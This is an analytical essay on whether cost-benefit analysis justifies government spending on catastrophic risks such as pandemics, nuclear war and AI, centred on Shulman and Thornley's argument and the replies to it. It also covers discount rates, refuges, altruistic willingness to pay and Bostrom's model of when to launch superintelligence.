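The table shows how the ratio changes with the inputs. In every case, the $400 billion cost is paid at the start and the benefits arrive after ten years.

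| Cut in risk | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1pp | $7 million | 7% | 1.6 |
| 0.5pp | $7 million | 7% | 8 |
| 0.5pp | $11.8 million | 3% | 20 |
| 0.1pp | $14.2 million | 7% | 3.3 |
| 0.1pp | $14.2 million | 3% | 4.8 |
| 0.1pp | $14.2 million | 2% | 5.3 |
| 0.5pp | $14.2 million | 7% | 16 |

The ratio depends more on the size of the cut than on anything else in the table. Changing the discount rate from 7% to 2% raises the ratio by about 60%, while changing the cut from 0.1pp to 0.5pp multiplies it by five. Economists can use market data and growth models to argue about the discount rate. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft of Circular A-4 for OMB, thought 7% was too high but suspected 2% might be too low, and suggested 3% as the default. There is no comparable literature on how the suite would affect the risk.

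The return to the 2003 circular also affects whose lives agencies count. Under the 2023 version, they could sometimes include benefits to people abroad in their main analysis. Under the 2003 version, they should focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Nearly all the lives the suite would save are abroad, so the main total would exclude them.

In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on some of the lives its rules save. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the change covers fine particles and ozone, and that the agency considered its earlier valuations too uncertain. The agency criticized the "false precision and confidence" of its past practice, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). Its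 administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied to critics that the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets pollution limits, ABC News (2026) reported.

Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing health risks, told Newsday that giving up these values would undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulation. He added that these rules account for a dominant share of the deaths that recent EPA regulations prevent. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (2026) defends the VSL as the best method available and argues that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis.

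The change concerns two pollutants at one agency, and the Transportation Department still publishes its VSL. But the change strengthens the objection about speculative probabilities. Estimates of deaths from air pollution rest on decades of research in large populations. An administration that finds those estimates too uncertain to convert into dollars is unlikely to accept a judgment that the suite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a catastrophe.

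### Newer estimates of the risk

Shulman and Thornley's own estimate for nuclear war is about 3% over the century, compared with Ord's 5%. Using it would lower the estimated ten-year risk of a global catastrophe from 1.85% to about 1.65%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower figures than Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and specialists in the various risks put it at about 6%.

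The superforecasters' 1% is about 0.13% per decade if the rate is constant. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove more than three quarters of that, which is hard to believe of any package of policies. The specialists' 6% is about 0.8% per decade, and the same cut would remove an eighth of it. Both comparisons overstate the share of risk the suite would have to remove, because the forecasts cover only extinction, and a catastrophe can kill 5 billion people without causing extinction. Even so, someone who shares the superforecasters' view has good reason to doubt the 0.1-point figure and would do better to judge the measures separately, starting with the cheapest.

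Faster progress in AI raises the estimate for this decade. Ord's 10% rests on an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, a date that now looks late. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2059, and Shulman and Thornley say their own expectations are closer to that. They concede that such answers can change a lot with the wording of the question, but note that by June 2022, AI systems had beaten ten-month-old forecasts by a surprising margin on two of four benchmarks.

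If the 10% risk fell evenly over the years to 2059 instead of over a century, the AI risk would be about 2.8% per decade instead of 1.05%, and the total for all three dangers would be about 3.6%. If the suite still removed the same share of the total risk, it would cut that risk by almost 0.2 percentage points, and the original ratio of 1.6 would roughly double. But the share might shrink, because quicker progress leaves less time for safety research to produce results.

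Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrived at a far larger budget for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He uses the same kind of valuation, in which a life worth $10 million makes removing a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

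For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year, while the suite includes $1 billion a year for AI. Jones's result depends on how much risk the money can remove, which is as hard to estimate for his budget as for Shulman and Thornley's, and the first billion dollars would probably achieve far more than the 300th billion. His figure still suggests that the $10 billion is well short of what CBA could support, so a smaller observatory and a much larger AI budget may do better on Ord's marginal test.

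## What governments should be asked for, and the limits on longtermism

A longtermist could accept every figure in the cost-benefit analysis and still think governments should do more than it justifies. A government that does only what the analysis justifies will leave in place some existential risk that it could have removed. Shulman and Thornley call the more ambitious alternative a strong longtermist policy, meaning one founded on the premise that the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss. They argue that longtermists shouldn't ask governments to adopt it.

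### The cost of a strong longtermist policy

Their complaint is that the longtermist argument overshoots, because it would justify extreme costs to people alive today for tiny cuts in existential risk.

Shulman and Thornley give examples of what such a government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that pose even a very small existential risk. It could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps deep underground, whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this quickly, it would have to raise taxes and cut programmes that do little about existential risk, such as Social Security, much medical care, parks and the arts. Strict limits on new technology could also deprive people of cures for their diseases.

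Most voters would turn against a government that did this. Shulman and Thornley therefore call the policy democratically unacceptable, by which they mean that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. They also see moral objections to imposing it, but the practical point is enough for their argument, because a campaign for it would almost certainly fail.

A CBA-driven policy has much better prospects. It rests largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety, so they rarely have to contribute much more than is in their interest, and officials already know the method. Still, people find it hard to grasp how likely or how bad a global catastrophe could be. Nearly everyone would gain from a safer world, but hardly anyone would gain enough personally to make working for it worthwhile, and politicians have little incentive to take it up. Longtermists can do this work because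 they are willing to make sacrifices for other people. Shulman and Thornley saw a promising sign in a bill requiring a federal assessment of catastrophic risks. A Senate committee passed it in 2022, and it later became law.

### How much existential risk would remain

Shulman and Thornley also claim that longtermists would lose little by asking governments only to follow CBA, which they think would lower existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy. One reason they give is that AI safety research and pandemic prevention, which longtermists prioritize, are also cheap ways to save lives in the near term.

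Nuclear war is the main exception. By Ord's estimates, humanity would eventually recover from nearly all full-scale nuclear wars, so a strong longtermist policy would probably move some money from nuclear measures to reducing risks from AI and pandemics. The shift might be modest, since even a war that didn't cause extinction could leave survivors more vulnerable to other dangers.

The rest of their case is that returns fall steeply as spending rises. A government following CBA would already have funded the best measures, and many measures make others less useful. Shulman and Thornley illustrate this with invented numbers for engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that such a pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size leads to an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 10% × 10% = 1%. Paying researchers to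 work more safely would halve the chance of an outbreak, and an observatory would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe:

- Safer research alone: 5% × 10% = 0.5%, a cut of 0.5pp.
- The observatory alone: 10% × 5% = 0.5%, also a cut of 0.5pp.
- Both together: 5% × 5% = 0.25%, a cut of 0.75pp.

Once the observatory exists, safer research removes only another 0.25pp, half of what it would have achieved alone.

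Returns do fall here, but not steeply. If CBA supported only the observatory and a strong longtermist policy funded both, the CBA-driven policy would achieve two thirds of the possible reduction. For it to achieve "almost as much" as the longtermist policy, the measures that fail a cost-benefit test would have to be much less effective than those that pass. Shulman and Thornley say they are, but give no figures. Some measures also strengthen each other. For example, an observatory's early warning is worth more if vaccine makers are ready to act on it.

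A simple formula shows how much the claim requires. Let *a* be the share of existential risk that a CBA-driven policy removes, and *b* the share of the remaining risk that a strong longtermist policy would remove on top. The CBA-driven policy then achieves this fraction of the full reduction:

a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × b).

If "almost as much" means at least 90%, and the CBA-driven policy halves the risk, the claim holds as long as the extra longtermist measures would remove no more than 11% of the remaining risk. But in their main calculation, Shulman and Thornley assume that the suite removes only about 5% of the risk of a global catastrophe. If it removed the same share of existential risk, the claim would hold only if the extra measures removed no more than 0.6% of the remaining risk. It is hard to believe that a government willing to pay almost any price could achieve so little. On their more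 optimistic estimate, in which the suite removes about 27% of the risk, the limit is about 4%.

The caution that makes the cost-benefit case persuasive also makes this claim harder to defend. But the suite is only part of what CBA could support. A larger AI budget like the one Jones calculates would remove more of the risk, and so would measures that pass a cost-benefit test only when several countries share the cost.

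The advice to longtermists doesn't really depend on the claim. Even if a CBA-driven policy would achieve only half the risk reduction of a strong longtermist policy, campaigning for it would still be the better choice if that campaign were more than twice as likely to succeed, and a campaign for a strong longtermist policy has almost no chance.

### Refuges and what citizens would pay

Cost-benefit analysis gives little support to what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is a refuge, a large and well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save only a small fraction of the present population, but those survivors might be enough to prevent a permanent collapse.

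The values in the main calculation show roughly how far a refuge falls short of passing a cost-benefit test. With a 1.85% chance of a catastrophe in the decade, a 5/9 chance of dying in it, a value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, a guaranteed place in a refuge is worth about $37,000. A refuge that cost $1 billion would have to protect about 27,000 Americans to pass.

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to close this gap by persuasion. They argue that CBA should include altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They take the argument from Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein's *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017). People care about wilderness, animals, foreigners and future generations, and they are worse off when a policy goes against these commitments. Posner and Sunstein think the best measure of that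 loss is what people would pay to avoid it, and that agencies should count it like any other loss.

US agencies have sometimes counted what people would pay to benefit others. The Department of Justice defended rules on disabled access partly by citing what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for others to have access, and noted that even pennies per person would be enough to justify the rules. In 1989, an appeals court struck down a method of calculating environmental damage because it ignored the value people place on the mere existence of wilderness. Posner and Sunstein suggest that leaving moral commitments out of an analysis might make a regulation "arbitrary" in the legal sense.

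One objection is that if I count my concern for the benefits you receive, I should also count my concern for the taxes you pay, and the two cancel out. Shulman and Thornley answer that future generations won't pay for refuges built today. That is true if the government funds them from current taxes, but less clearly true if it borrows. Another objection is that charities, rather than governments, should serve people's moral commitments. They reply that many people will contribute only if they know others will too, and a government can guarantee that.

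If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, CBA plus AWTP would support spending $1.65 billion a year (330 million × $5). Shulman and Thornley think this would pay for extensive refuges. Over ten years it comes to $16.5 billion, more than the suite includes for AI.

The $5 is an illustration and doesn't come from a survey. The evidence Shulman and Thornley do cite concerns moral judgments. In a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. These results suggest that many people who don't think like longtermists haven't thought about the distant future. But respondents could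 call extinction uniquely bad without giving anything up, and the study that Baum cites found that people heavily discounted lives saved decades later. Shulman and Thornley also point to environmentalism, which grew from a fringe movement into a major moral cause in about sixty years. That precedent is hopeful, but sixty years is slow when their calculation covers a single decade.

### Keeping to the standard in private

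Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists may try to change what citizens want, but should not urge governments to go beyond it. They reject the idea of asking for what CBA and AWTP support until governments have funded it, then lobbying for more. They also reject pressing for more behind closed doors in the meantime.

One of their reasons is that longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. The other is that distrust could keep longtermists out of policy altogether, which would be worse for both present and future people. People alive today would benefit from longtermists' work on catastrophe policy, but may worry that longtermists with real influence would use the government to burden them for the sake of the distant future.

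Shulman and Thornley compare this to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man stranded in the desert promises to pay a passing driver for a lift home. Once he is home, paying will no longer benefit him. If he always does what is best for himself, and the driver can tell, the driver will leave him there. He would do better to be someone who keeps such promises. Longtermists are in the same position, because after gaining influence they would have reason to ask for more. Secretly planning to do so would defeat the purpose of their promise.

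The comparison is imperfect because Parfit's driver can read the hitchhiker's intentions, while voters can't see what longtermists say in private. Longtermists are also a loose group, and none of them can make promises for the rest. Shulman and Thornley's practical suggestions partly address these problems. Longtermists can defend the standard publicly, build a reputation for cooperating, and support writing the standard into executive orders and statutes, which would bind officials whatever they privately believe.

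### Objections from Ord and Chappell

Ord denied that longtermism has to require excessive sacrifices. Many moral views treat extinction as especially bad, including the view that each generation is a partner in a chain of some 10,000 generations and has a duty not to end it. Even someone who thinks that people matter equally whenever they live can limit the sacrifices a government may force on anyone. People who give equal weight to foreigners usually accept such limits too. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, with 1% of world output as a possible longer-term target. He saw the strong longtermist policy as a straw man and asked whether anyone seriously advocated it.

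Thornley agreed that some longtermist arguments wouldn't lead to excessive spending. He objected that governments can't use them to work out how much a measure must reduce risk per $1 billion to be worth funding, whereas they can with CBA. On the cautious assumptions, that threshold is about 1.5 in a million over the decade. Having a threshold is an advantage, although it changes whenever officials change the discount rate or the value they assign to a life. Ord's target may not conflict with CBA, since Jones's results often support spending 1% of output on reducing AI risk alone.

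Ord also disliked the phrase "democratically unacceptable". He argued that voters elect leaders partly to see what the public hasn't yet seen, and that we admire people who acted ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery. He gave the example of a safety rule that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life in expectation, which is inefficient but which nobody would call undemocratic. Thornley accepted this and said that a policy becomes unacceptable only when its cost exceeds what citizens would pay by both a large factor and a large amount. A government could therefore go slightly beyond CBA plus AWTP without being democratically unacceptable, so the case against asking it to do so has to rest on the argument about trust.

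Another reader, apparently the philosopher Richard Chappell, worried that the paper would rule out campaigning for any reform that isn't already popular, such as closing factory farms. Thornley replied that the objection was to governments imposing such policies, not to citizens advocating them, and the 2025 text refers explicitly to governments "implementing" them. This only partly answers the worry, because on the paper's view longtermists may try to persuade other citizens but still shouldn't lobby for measures that citizens wouldn't yet pay for. Under the same rule, campaigners against factory farming couldn't ask legislators for a ban until enough voters wanted one.

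Ord thought cost-benefit arguments influence civil servants but bore or repel many voters and politicians. Thornley explained that cost-benefit analysis plus altruistic willingness to pay is a test of which policies to ask for, and that longtermists can defend those policies with whatever arguments persuade people. Ord then thought their views were close.

Another reader thought that $1 billion could buy useful refuges, so refuges are a poor example of an extreme burden. Thornley agreed, and said the burden would come from the whole of a strong longtermist policy, which would include building many large refuges. A $1 billion refuge would cost about $3 per American, less than the $5 used as an illustration. The same reader estimated that storing five years of food for the US population might cost $1 trillion, while preparing to produce emergency foods quickly would cost hundreds of millions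 of dollars and pass a cost-benefit test.

Another reader pointed out that what governments should fund is a different question from where a donor can do the most good. On the cautious assumptions, the suite would save an expected 5 million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each. That is a bargain for an agency that values a life at $7 million, but a donor who cares only about people alive today could probably save more by giving to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends.

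### Whether present people would want faster AI

Counting only people alive today supports spending more on AI safety, but it might also support building advanced AI sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best for existing people to launch AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If the only options are never launching and launching now with a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

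(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

Waiting is also an option, and it gives safety researchers time to lower the risk. In his basic model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + ρ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where *p* is the risk from launching now, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The table applies the formula to safety work that lowers the risk by 10% a year. The 20% row matches Ord's estimate of the chance that human-level AI, once it exists, leads to an existential catastrophe.

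| Risk if launched now | No discounting | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 13.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting here because most of the benefit lies centuries away. It also lowers the 97% threshold to about 44% at a 3% rate and 26% at the official 7% rate. Bostrom's own discount rates are lower than 7% and reflect only impatience, whereas the official rate also reflects what money could earn elsewhere. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, which Bostrom considers in another version of the model, the 26% threshold would rise to about 63%.

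His more detailed models often favour developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it while researchers study the finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that a full answer would need to consider other factors. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent.

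Shulman and Thornley's standard needn't give the same answer as Bostrom's model. The value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk. Bostrom notes that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and some of his models account for this. AWTP would also include what citizens would pay to protect their descendants.

Still, a cost-benefit analysis of slowing AI down would have to include the people who die while waiting for better medicine. Longtermists can accept much longer waits. Bostrom found in earlier work that if all possible future people count, even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile when they lower existential risk. Longtermists and people who rely on cost-benefit analysis could therefore agree on funding AI safety research but disagree by decades about when to deploy the most powerful systems.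 Shulman and Thornley's case for "almost as much" is mainly about spending. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures, so a disagreement about timing could divide the two groups more than any difference in budgets.
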